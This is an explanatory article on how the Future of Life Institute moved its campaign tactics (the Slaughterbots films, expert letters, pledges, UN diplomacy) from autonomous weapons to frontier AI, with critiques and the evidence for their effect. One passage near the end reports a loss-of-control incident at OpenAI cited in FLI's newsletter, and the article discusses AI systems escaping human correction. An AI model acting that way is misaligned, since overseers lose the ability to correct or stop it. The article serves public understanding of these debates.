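# How the Future of Life Institute carried its campaign tactics from autonomous weapons to frontier AI

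## The Future of Life Institute and its two campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns against extreme, large-scale risks from technology. It has run two long campaigns about artificial intelligence. The first dates from 2015 and seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets on their own. The second took shape in 2023 and seeks to halt the race among companies to build ever more capable AI. FLI tried out films, pledges, expert letters and UN diplomacy in the weapons campaign, then used most of them against the AI companies, adding national advertising and a coalition that includes a teachers' union and a congress of Christian leaders. It never dropped the weapons campaign, and in autumn 2026 it was co-sponsoring a forum in New York at which ministers called for treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

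### People and money

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who became a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who became a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's own chronology, *Our history*, gives the founding date as May 2014, the month of the launch event at MIT. All five founders were still on the board in May 2026.

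Tegmark and Aguirre have changed titles at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax filings, lists Tegmark as president every year from 2015 to 2024 and Aguirre as executive director from 2022. Both men signed FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) under those titles. Tegmark was therefore president at the time of the 2017 and 2021 films, the 2018 pledge and the 2023 letter. By May 2026, FLI's *Our people* listed Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair. FLI's profile page *Anthony Aguirre* gives his new title at the top but still calls him "Executive Director" in the biography.

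Elon Musk supplied the first large sum, $10 million in 2015, for research on AI safety. FLI awarded $7 million of it to 37 projects in a first round. Musk's money cannot all have reached FLI's accounts that year, since its contributions from all donors totalled $2.1 million. The organisation stayed small for years. Volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna as coordinator. FLI spent $1.95 million in 2017, the year of its first weapons film, and $469,000 in 2020, and reported no salaries in either year.

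In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million. Summaries of FLI often wrongly give that figure as its endowment. FLI recorded a $123.6 million loss on asset sales in 2021. In 2022, according to a financial statement in the German parliament's lobby register, it lost another $150.8 million on its investments and granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations. Its net assets fell that year from $537 million to $11.6 million.

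Spending nonetheless rose, to $17.4 million in 2024 and $46.2 million in 2025. FLI put its 2024 income at about $85,000 and wrote that its endowment covered the rest, but its tax filing for that year records $21.1 million in contributions. Both figures can be right if a related body holds the endowment and passes money to FLI as contributions. The filing supports this inference, because it shows that a related organisation, not FLI, paid Tegmark's entire $457,840 that year. FLI's own balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to how much of Buterin's gift remains.

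This money lets FLI do things that a small disarmament group cannot. FLI was itself roughly comparable to such a group in 2020, when it had an income of $482,000, spent nearly all of it, and had nobody on the payroll. An organisation in that position can write a letter and collect signatures, but it cannot buy airtime or keep policy staff in Washington, Brussels and London for years while a law or treaty is negotiated. FLI now does both. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* records $5.8 million spent on media and outreach in 2025, and its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* records $1.86 million spent on marketing and communication the year before.

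FLI also funds other groups' work, and grants made up $26.7 million of its 2025 budget, more than half. In 2024 the recipients included the Federation of American Scientists ($1.5 million), the youth network Encode ($250,000) and The Elders, a group of former world leaders ($294,160). Encode and The Elders have also signed or sponsored campaign initiatives with FLI, so a partner's endorsement is not always independent.

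The endowment also lets FLI turn down money. FLI accepts none from governments or from companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and it names Musk's SpaceXAI among the firms it refuses. Tallinn is both a past donor and a director, and an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* excluded him from its assurance that donors do not influence FLI's positions. The current edition says he is one of five directors, all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy.

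FLI's first weapons letter, film and pledge all came before Buterin's gift, so this wealth does not explain them. It matters much more for what FLI did afterwards.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The weapon compares its sensor readings with a stored description of a target and strikes when the two match. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, as the Turkish news channel Anews explained in its report on the Geneva talks of November 2026. The definition depends on function, so a drone whose remote pilot chooses each target does not qualify, however advanced it is, and some weapons that do qualify use no AI.

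States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its separate protocols restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a further protocol on autonomous weapons that binds the states that join it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organisations, launched its campaign for a treaty in 2013, a year before FLI existed.

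The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. The threat of an objection is enough to make the others weaken a text in advance until the most reluctant state can accept it. Before the November 2026 conference, a group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The CCW conference then gave the experts two more years of talks but no mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States and Russia were reportedly among the states opposed to such a mandate.

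### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write a contract, debug a program and explain a poem, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays. The models that qualify as frontier AI change as more capable ones are released. In its March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", FLI set the threshold for its proposed pause at "more powerful than GPT-4", a model that OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier.

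In October 2025, FLI issued a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system existed at the time.

The two targets pose different problems for a campaigner. Armed forces buy autonomous weapons, and states can ban them through an existing forum, though it works poorly. Private companies build frontier AI, and no treaty body was dedicated to it in 2023. A film about a small drone that kills people shows a threat an audience can picture, whereas superintelligence is a prediction, and serious researchers disagree about whether and when it will come true.

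### Why one organisation took up both

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its *About us* page, written in 2021 or later, that its mission is to steer artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear technology away from extreme risks and towards benefiting life. FLI did not start as a disarmament group, and under this mission a technology falls within its scope because of the scale of harm it could cause. Weapons, superintelligence and engineered viruses all qualify.

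That formulation came later and is tidier than anything FLI offered at the time. Its first large event, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, brought AI builders together with economists, lawyers and ethicists to discuss how to make AI beneficial. The weapons letter followed in July. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, both professors of AI, announced it at a research conference in Buenos Aires, and the Future of Life Institute (2015) described it as a letter "we've helped organize", with over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* explains the letter in a single sentence, which says that concerns about autonomous weapons led to an open letter calling for a ban. FLI's later chronology leaves the letter out and dates the launch of its weapons campaign to August 2020, when it published a policy position.

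The weapons campaign probably owed more to FLI's contacts than to a long-term plan. FLI had brought together AI researchers over questions of safety, some of them were alarmed about weapons, and the press took their signatures seriously. FLI could call on the same kind of people later. Russell, who announced the weapons letter in 2015, sat on the panel that graded AI companies for FLI's first AI Safety Index in 2024. Between those years, FLI used the method on a third technology, nuclear weapons. By its own count, it mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries behind the 2017 treaty that prohibits them, and it showed a video at the UN during the proceedings.

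| Date | What FLI issued | What it asked for or showed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | A ban |
| November 2017 | *Slaughterbots*, a short film | A warning about autonomous weapons |
| July 2018 (June in FLI's chronology) | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | No machine should take the decision to kill a person |
| December 2021 | *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, a sequel | Autonomous weapons as a present fact |
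| March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the pause letter | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| 2026 (declaration in March) | Pro-Human AI Declaration and "Protect What's Human" advertising | Human control of AI and liability for AI companies |

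### Four results, and the question of cause

A tactic can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to distinguish four results. *Attention* means that people notice. Fortune covered the 2015 letter on the day FLI released it, under the headline *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015). *Agenda* means that officials take up the demand, as the ministers in New York did when they called for treaty negotiations. *Rules* means a law or a treaty, such as the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Conduct* means that developers or armed forces act differently, as a company would if it postponed a training run because of the pause letter.

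Success at one stage of a campaign does not guarantee success at the next. The ministers in New York wanted negotiations to begin in November, but the CCW declined to begin them that month. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier-model safety bill that FLI supported, but the governor vetoed it. Even an adopted treaty does not ensure that every state will follow its rules, because it binds only the states that join.

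Showing that a campaign produced a result is harder than spotting the result. FLI describes the AI Act as a milestone it "helped shape", and the sequence of events fits that claim. In June 2020 FLI published an open letter asking the European Commission to consider the future capabilities of AI when drafting regulation. In March 2022 Tegmark testified in the European Parliament on general-purpose systems, which the final Act covers. But general-purpose chatbots also reached the public while the law was being negotiated, and legislators might have covered such systems without any prompting. Other groups lobbied too. Stop Killer Robots was already working on autonomous weapons before FLI existed. In the United States, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a surge of populist and bipartisan discontent with AI companies gave safety advocates a new opening, so part of what follows the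 2026 declaration might have happened anyway.

Stronger evidence of FLI's influence could exist in principle. For the AI Act, it would be a dated draft without the provision, a later draft with the provision in words close to FLI's proposal, and a negotiator with no reason to flatter FLI who remembered where the words came from. For public attention, a jump in news coverage or searches in the days after a film or letter came out would be strong evidence if no major AI product had launched in the month before. The pause letter doesn't meet that condition, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. Influence on company conduct is the hardest to trace, since companies seldom credit their critics. Evidence of it would be an internal record that mentioned the campaign, or a costly change with no commercial or legal reason behind it.

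There is another reason to be cautious about FLI's assessments of its own work. In its annual report, FLI presents the passage of the AI Act as a sign that its advocacy works, and the coalition behind the vetoed SB 1047 as proof that similar laws are "only a matter of time". If FLI counts both a win and a defeat as progress, outsiders can't learn much from either about whether its tactics worked.

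## Short films: Slaughterbots and its successors

In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes about palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. Stuart Russell, who had helped announce the 2015 open letter against such weapons, thought the campaign's message still wasn't getting through. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said a very senior US Defense Department official had assured him at a meeting that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* films (Crowder 2017). Russell had a different danger in mind. He reasoned that if someone with expert advisers could misunderstand so badly, probably everyone else did too, and that a film would make the point clear.

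Russell, an ally of FLI, wrote a one-page treatment and then happened to meet people who could produce it. Little of his draft survived. The production company invented the opening scene and, as far as Russell remembered, the title. FLI paid for the film and released it, but got involved only once Russell and the producers had roughly agreed on a script. The film can't have cost much, given how small FLI's whole budget was that year.

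### How the film persuades

The film opens with the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, showing a live audience the company's new product, a tiny drone with face recognition, evasive flying and an explosive charge. The drone performs some tricks, then blasts open a mannequin's skull. "Nuclear is obsolete", the executive declares. Brimelow quotes more of the pitch in *The short film 'Slaughterbots' depicts a dystopian future of killer drones*, including the promise that the customer has only to "characterize" an enemy and "release the swarm". The executive claims that a $25 million order will kill half a city.

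A sales talk suits technical exposition because audiences have watched many phone and car launches and expect someone on a stage to explain what the product does and what it costs. The format also lets a character make claims that the filmmakers needn't defend. When Crowder asked whether the drones could really evade any countermeasure, as the executive boasts, Russell replied that "of course, he would say that", then added that he knew of no effective countermeasures.

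Next, attackers get hold of the drones and use them to kill sitting members of Congress and, later, student activists. Heavier drones blow holes in walls so that the others can get inside, and armed police patrol deserted streets. The film passes quickly over how the attackers obtained the weapons, a step that critics later challenged. Nobody can say who sent the drones, and a government can't threaten to retaliate against an attacker it can't identify. This anonymity is also part of the campaigners' real case. In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh, Russell and Tegmark warn of low-cost micro-robots that could "anonymously kill thousands".

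Russell appears as himself for about the last forty seconds. He tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation" and shows the result of integrating and miniaturising technologies that already exist. His appearance changes how a viewer takes the preceding seven minutes, because a professor of computer science is now vouching for the fiction, much as he would by signing an expert letter. The makers also worked to make the film look realistic. Crowder assumed that the drone on stage was real and remotely controlled, but every drone in the film, including the one in the executive's hand, was computer-generated.

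### The argument about mass destruction

The film argues that autonomous weapons remove the limit that manpower places on the size of an attack. An attack with ten thousand remotely piloted drones needs roughly ten thousand pilots, whom somebody must recruit, train and house. If the drones choose their own targets, the attacker can use as many as it can buy. In a city of a million people, the executive's $25 million works out at $50 for each of 500,000 victims. Russell said that if a machine makes the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same operation and the company buys more hardware when it needs to.

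The film has no time to explain several implications of the argument. Russell thought the weapon would need to be only 90 percent reliable, or even 50 percent, because an attacker can send more. Small groups gain little from autonomy because they can pilot a few dozen drones themselves, and autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands. A treaty would therefore have to prevent mass production, but it could succeed without stopping hobbyists. Russell's model was the Chemical Weapons Convention. He pointed out that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but nobody mass-produces the weapons, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing large orders. He could even accept a ban that covered antipersonnel weapons but allowed autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat, where the potential for mass killing is smaller.

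Humanitarian groups raised different objections, which apply even to a single weapon that kills one person. Human Rights Watch's *Bringing Dystopian Dogs to Heel* (2025) objects that autonomous weapons operate "without meaningful human control" and threaten human rights, including the right to life. On this view, a machine that decides to kill violates the dignity of the person it kills, and nobody can properly be held responsible for its mistakes. The laws of war also require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, which a machine may do badly.

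The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the drone in the film, which kills its target and spares the neighbour. It is far more precise than most bombs. Russell thinks this makes the weapon worse, since an attacker could kill the members of one political party and keep the city intact. A lawyer worried about civilians caught in the blast would normally count precision as a merit. Conversely, a single expensive autonomous missile offends against human dignity but can't cause mass destruction through sheer numbers.

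### Geneva and the audience figures

The Future of Life Institute's page for the film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), lists its release date as 13 November 2017. That day, according to Cobb's *The serious stuff* (2017), the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts opened its first meeting on autonomous weapons, which ran to 17 November and which organisers expected more than 70 states to attend. Digital Trends reported that Stop Killer Robots showed the film at an event it hosted in Geneva during the talks. The choice of date and place put the film in front of the few hundred people whose job that week was to discuss autonomous weapons. It also confused people about who had made the film. Cobb credited Stop Killer Robots, as did the introduction to a critical essay by Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth.

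The talks ended with an agreement to keep talking, and there's no sign that the film affected that outcome. Its effect on public attention is easier to show. On 5 December Crowder reported hundreds of thousands of YouTube hits. By 22 December the count had passed two million, with dozens of news stories, according to an opponent of the film who had no reason to inflate the figure. Common Dreams (2017) called the film viral in its report on the talks. The UN meeting would have drawn some coverage anyway, but many of these stories were about the film itself, so FLI can fairly take credit for the attention.

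Four years later, in the press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), FLI claimed over 70 million views for the film. It didn't break the total down by platform or explain how it got the number. The number could be right, since the film had circulated for four years and FLI may have added up views from several sites. But outsiders can't check it, and platforms differ in how many seconds of watching they count as a view, so the earlier figure of two million is more reliable.

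A few officials and politicians also responded. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre, referring to the film, fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. Andrew Yang linked to the film during his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination and called for a global ban. These responses are modest evidence that the film affected the agenda, though most advocacy videos have less.

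### Scharre's objections and later drone warfare

The most serious criticism came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (Crowder, 2018, *Don't fear the robopocalypse*). "As a piece of propaganda, it works great", he wrote of *Slaughterbots* in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017, but he thought the film failed miserably as an argument for a ban. CNAS reprinted the opening of his article as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017).

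Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions about how people would use it: that governments would mass-produce micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He called them "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which is hostile to a ban, quotes all four in full. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in January 2018 in the magazine that had published Scharre's criticism, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces the main passages.

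On mass production, the four pointed to the Switchblade, an antipersonnel drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres that was already in production and came with a launcher for several at once, though they conceded that it needed a radio link to an operator. They also cited a 2016 test in which three US fighter jets released 103 small unarmed drones that coordinated among themselves. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and more numerous. They have been right about price. *Drones* (2024), a blogger's review of the subject, estimates that the cost of precision strike fell by a factor of ten to a hundred during the war in Ukraine. It also notes that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots. Armies buy cheap drones to hit soldiers and vehicles, and no government is known to have built a stock of palm-sized face-recognising drones for killing a population.

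That absence has more than one explanation. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* inferred from the absence that such drones were "not so easy or useful". Russell had estimated that the job would take less than two years, but only with a wartime crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Nobody is known to have run one, so his estimate remains untested.

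Scharre was most confident about defences. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones. He said "something as simple as chicken wire" could stop the ones in the film, and if heavier drones blew a hole in the wall, defenders could add another layer. Russell and his co-authors replied that after 40,000 bomber sorties against British cities in the Blitz, countermeasures were no more than 1.5 percent effective, lower than nine months earlier. The analogy shows that a desperate government can fail to find a defence quickly, but it is weak evidence about drones, which are slower and more fragile than bombers though also much harder to spot.

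Experience in Ukraine supports part of each position. Choussat (2026) reports that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets, so defences do work. Yet he also judges these drones strategically decisive. An army can afford to lose three out of four if they are cheap enough, which is why Russell said that 50 percent reliability would do. Detection also remains a problem. An expert told Scientific American that radar operators who tune their equipment to find small drones "pick up every bird that flies by".

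Defences have also encouraged autonomy, an effect that neither side of the 2017 exchange made much of. Jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, so designers have built drones that don't need the link, and better jamming gives them more reason to remove the human operator. The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* gives the example of Russia's Orlan-10, whose autonomous features helped it get past Ukrainian countermeasures. Russell had worried about this development, although it came about through ordinary battlefield competition and not because anyone wanted a weapon of mass destruction.

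Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up best. The reply argued that micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles and that the armed group ISIS, with an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could have bought millions of them "if they were available on the black market". That sum would buy two million drones at $1,000 each, a price that is no longer far-fetched. The weak part of the argument is the assumption about the black market. Experts told The Cipher Brief they were baffled that terrorists had not yet carried out the kind of armed drone attack the experts feared. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine got drones close to major air bases in what *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack* calls a police state, so guards and fences are clearly not enough. But a government at war planned that operation, and its targets were air bases, not crowds. Participants in the discussion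 of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* still disagree about whether swarms will become standard goods that smugglers can move like rifles.

Finally, Scharre doubted that a treaty would help. He argued that nobody can keep the underlying technology away from would-be terrorists, because hobbyist drones are everywhere, and that it wasn't even clear a ban would cover the film's fairly discriminate weapons. The reply called this pessimism "inconsistent with the historical record". The two sides partly agree about homemade weapons, since Russell had already conceded that a treaty wouldn't stop small quantities. They disagree about whether large quantities require factories and suppliers that a treaty can supervise. The collapse in prices weakens FLI's case on this point. *Drones* concludes that individuals can now afford precision strikes, which makes a ban harder to enforce, though it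 also makes the film's threat more believable.

### Whether such fiction changes opinion

Lee feared that "over-dramatic films" might cause panic where calm discussion was needed. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quoted a passage from Scharre's 2018 book in which he wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. FLI evidently hoped that fiction would win support for a treaty. They all assumed that such films move people.

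Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested that belief in a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, which they also summarised for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and asked which films and series on a list of popular science fiction each person had seen. Half answered the film questions before giving their views on the weapons, so that killer robots from films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. The survey also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's reactions.

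Neither treatment had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike these weapons because of what the weapons would do.

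The result weakens the charge that FLI was scaremongering, because the public seems to have been worried already, but it also suggests that frightening films add little to the worry. The study is a limited guide to the effect of *Slaughterbots*. Young and Carpenter reminded people of films they had seen, perhaps years before, rather than showing them one. Most of those films were Hollywood entertainment and, unlike *Slaughterbots*, didn't end with a professor asking for a treaty. People who watch a lot of science fiction may also differ from others in ways that partly explain the extra opposition among fans.

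Experiments in which people watched films or clips have found effects, though on other topics. In one, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea of such robots afterwards than people who watched a control film, and this was associated with more willingness to use them. The results held two weeks later. Küster, in *I saw it on YouTube*, studied the responses of 160 people to short online clips of advanced robots and found that exposure influenced their attitudes towards future AI. No published experiment appears to have tested *Slaughterbots* itself. A useful one would randomly assign people to watch the film or a neutral video, then ask them about a treaty some weeks later.

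Until someone does this, press coverage is the best-supported benefit. In an earlier post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that support for a ban didn't change when the survey named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of describing a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. But the term seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign. A film called *Slaughterbots* probably works the same way, by giving journalists a reason to write about a slow diplomatic process.

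### The 2021 sequel

FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which did not open treaty negotiations. The sequel shows many kinds of armed groups using autonomous weapons against civilians. It had over two million YouTube views by 8 December, a total the first film took weeks to reach. By then FLI had Buterin's money and an established title, so the faster start doesn't prove the sequel was more persuasive.

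The larger change was in what FLI asked viewers to do. Russell's appeal in 2017 was general, but the sequel adopted the International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC) call for a binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) sent FLI's subscribers to an Amnesty International petition and announced a panel with Tegmark, Russell and speakers from Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC. FLI had also begun to use both arguments at once. In the press release, Tegmark spoke of "cheap weapons of mass destruction", while Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's work on the subject, wanted a red line "that AI must never decide to kill people".

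In the press release, FLI also claimed that events had vindicated the first film. Critics had called it unrealistic and technically unfeasible, FLI said, but since then "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". Scharre had not made that objection, and had agreed that the technology was available. FLI had also broadened the term. In 2017 a slaughterbot was a palm-sized drone that recognised faces and killed its targets, but by 2021 FLI was using the word for any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. Some weapon may have met that broader definition in combat, though the release names neither the weapon nor the battle. The film's scenario of mass killing by swarm had not happened.

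FLI used the name again in March 2025 for its video *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*. This is probably the 2025 sequel that some lists of FLI's work include, though judging by its title, it is more likely an explainer than a third drama.

### Films about frontier AI

FLI's best-known drama after it turned to frontier AI was still about weapons. *Artificial Escalation*, released in 2023 and produced by Space Film & VFX, the company behind the 2021 sequel, is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both built AI into their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time to decide. Events then spin out of control, according to the plot summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023). The subject is broader than autonomous weapons, which *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine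 countries, calls "an edge case" among military uses of AI. It is also closer to what worries Scharre, who raised the possibility of a "flash war" in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In such a war, machines would react to each other so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation.

*Artificial Escalation* shows people losing control of a crisis, but its plot doesn't require a machine more capable than its makers. FLI's later campaign centres on the danger of such a machine, which is much harder to film. A film about a drone attack can show the seller, the price, the weapon and the victim. Losing control of an advanced AI means that people can no longer correct or stop a system whose aims differ from theirs. Such a system might appear to be doing its job for most of the story, and the decisive events would happen inside a data centre, leaving little to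 show except people looking at screens.

A film about superintelligence is also hard to write. A superintelligence would by definition outperform every human at planning, so nobody can know what it would do, but a drama has to show something. Critics can then look for a simple way to defeat whatever plan the writer invents. That was a fair test of *Slaughterbots*, which made an argument about a particular weapon. The case for worrying about superintelligence doesn't depend on any one plan, but a film with an implausible plan will make the whole case look silly.

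Russell's closing speech also would not work in a film about superintelligence. In 2017 he could tell viewers that the components already existed, which any engineer could check, but an expert speaking about superintelligence could offer only a disputed forecast. Another obstacle is that a film about an AI that escapes human control reminds viewers of Skynet. Russell wanted *Slaughterbots* to replace that image in officials' minds with something small, cheap and plausible.

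FLI's later videos on frontier AI rely more on people explaining things. Its recent releases include Tegmark's 2024 Web Summit talk, on building AI as a tool instead of artificial general intelligence, and a March 2025 video that promises an alternative to stopping AI. The title of its July 2025 video, *AI's first kill and why top experts predict our extinction*, links weapons to superintelligence by using a killing by a machine to introduce the prediction.

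Real incidents may now give FLI evidence that fiction can't. The newsletter in which Jones promoted the 2021 sequel opened its August 2026 issue with a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI, under the heading "The most urgent warning shot yet". FLI can present such an incident as fact, much as Russell presented existing drone technology in 2017, but it still has to explain to a general audience what the software did and why that was dangerous.

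## Pledges by researchers and companies

People who sign an open letter usually ask others to act, whereas people who sign a pledge promise to act in a certain way themselves, and outsiders can later check whether they did. The 2015 weapons letter called on governments to agree on a ban and did not require the researchers who signed it to change their own work. FLI moved partway towards a pledge in 2017 with a set of principles, and followed in July 2018 with a pledge on autonomous weapons.

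### From the Asilomar principles to the 2018 pledge

In January 2017 FLI brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They kept the 23 draft principles that at least 90 percent of them supported. The principles cover subjects from research funding to superintelligence. Two of them are that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Thousands of people signed the principles, including Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and California's legislature endorsed them by resolution in 2018.

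Endorsing the principles did not commit anyone to a specific action. The wording "should be avoided" does not specify who must avoid an arms race, and an engineer at an arms company could agree with it because he believed the other side had started the race.

Tegmark announced the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* on 18 July 2018 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. Signers called on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. Because such laws didn't yet exist, signers also promised that in the meantime they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

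The pledge's moral reason is that machines should not decide to kill, because nobody may be culpable for the death. Its practical reason is that with these weapons, unlike with nuclear, chemical or biological ones, a single group acting alone could start an arms race that the world lacks the tools to manage. Toby Walsh, who had helped announce the 2015 letter, made the moral case at the launch, saying that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, 2018).

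At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations and signed the pledge itself, later counted over 230 organisations and over 3,000 individuals. The best-known signatories were Musk and the three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman). They featured in headlines such as DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge to Not Develop* (2018), a report circulated by an information centre of the US Defense Department. Musk's signature was not very surprising, since he was FLI's first large donor and sat on its advisory board, though Fortune (2018) mistakenly placed him on its board.

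Google DeepMind is at the top of the list of organisations that signed the pledge, but Google, SpaceX, Tesla, OpenAI and Microsoft are not on it, which was easy to overlook in headlines about "tech leaders". Dozens of Google employees signed as individuals, including Jeff Dean, then head of the company's AI research.

The list also shows that signatures were barely checked. Two companies, Neuron Soundware and Rushboard Technologies, appear twice, and one entry among the organisations reads only "founder". The individuals include a baker, a ballet dancer and a circus artist, who may well be sincere but would not have been asked to build a weapon. Most signers were in effect adding their names to a demand, as they would with an open letter.

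### What the pledge left out

FLI's press release called the pledge the first "concrete action" by AI leaders after years of voicing concerns. But it can be hard to tell whether someone has broken the pledge, because its text gives only the usual short description of autonomous weapons and never defines its terms. It might cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, or a drone that picks its own target while a soldier watches, ready to cancel the strike.

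"Support" is even vaguer. An engineer who writes targeting software clearly supports a weapon, but the word could also cover a company that rents computing power to an army or launches its satellites. The pledge doesn't specify whether a chief executive's signature binds the company, or what signers should do if their employer takes on such work. It creates no monitoring body, requires no reports and carries no penalty. FLI could remove a signer who broke the pledge, but the text includes no procedure for doing so.

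There is a case for leaving these things out. States had spent years in Geneva without agreeing on a definition, and waiting for one would have left the pledge with no signers in 2018. Even a vague promise can stigmatize a kind of work, which was one of the pledge's stated aims. But almost any later conduct can be interpreted as consistent with such a promise.

### What the signers did next

In June 2018, a month before the pledge that DeepMind signed, Google published AI principles that excluded weapons. Thousands of its employees had protested that year against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. DeepMind therefore committed to little beyond what its parent company had just promised under pressure from staff.

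Google withdrew its promise on 4 February 2025, when it removed the passage on weapons from its principles. Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, and another executive explained the new version in a company blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models were not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

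None of this clearly breaks the pledge, because deleting a company rule is not developing a weapon, and there is no public evidence that DeepMind has worked on one that chooses its own targets. But it is hard to square with the pledge's call for strong norms against these weapons, which Hassabis signed before helping to explain why his company was dropping such a norm. Legg, who stayed at Google DeepMind, is in much the same position. When about 200 DeepMind employees asked their leaders in 2024 to end military contracts, they appealed to Google's AI principles. These were the company's own rules, so they gave the employees a stronger basis for their request than a signature on FLI's website.

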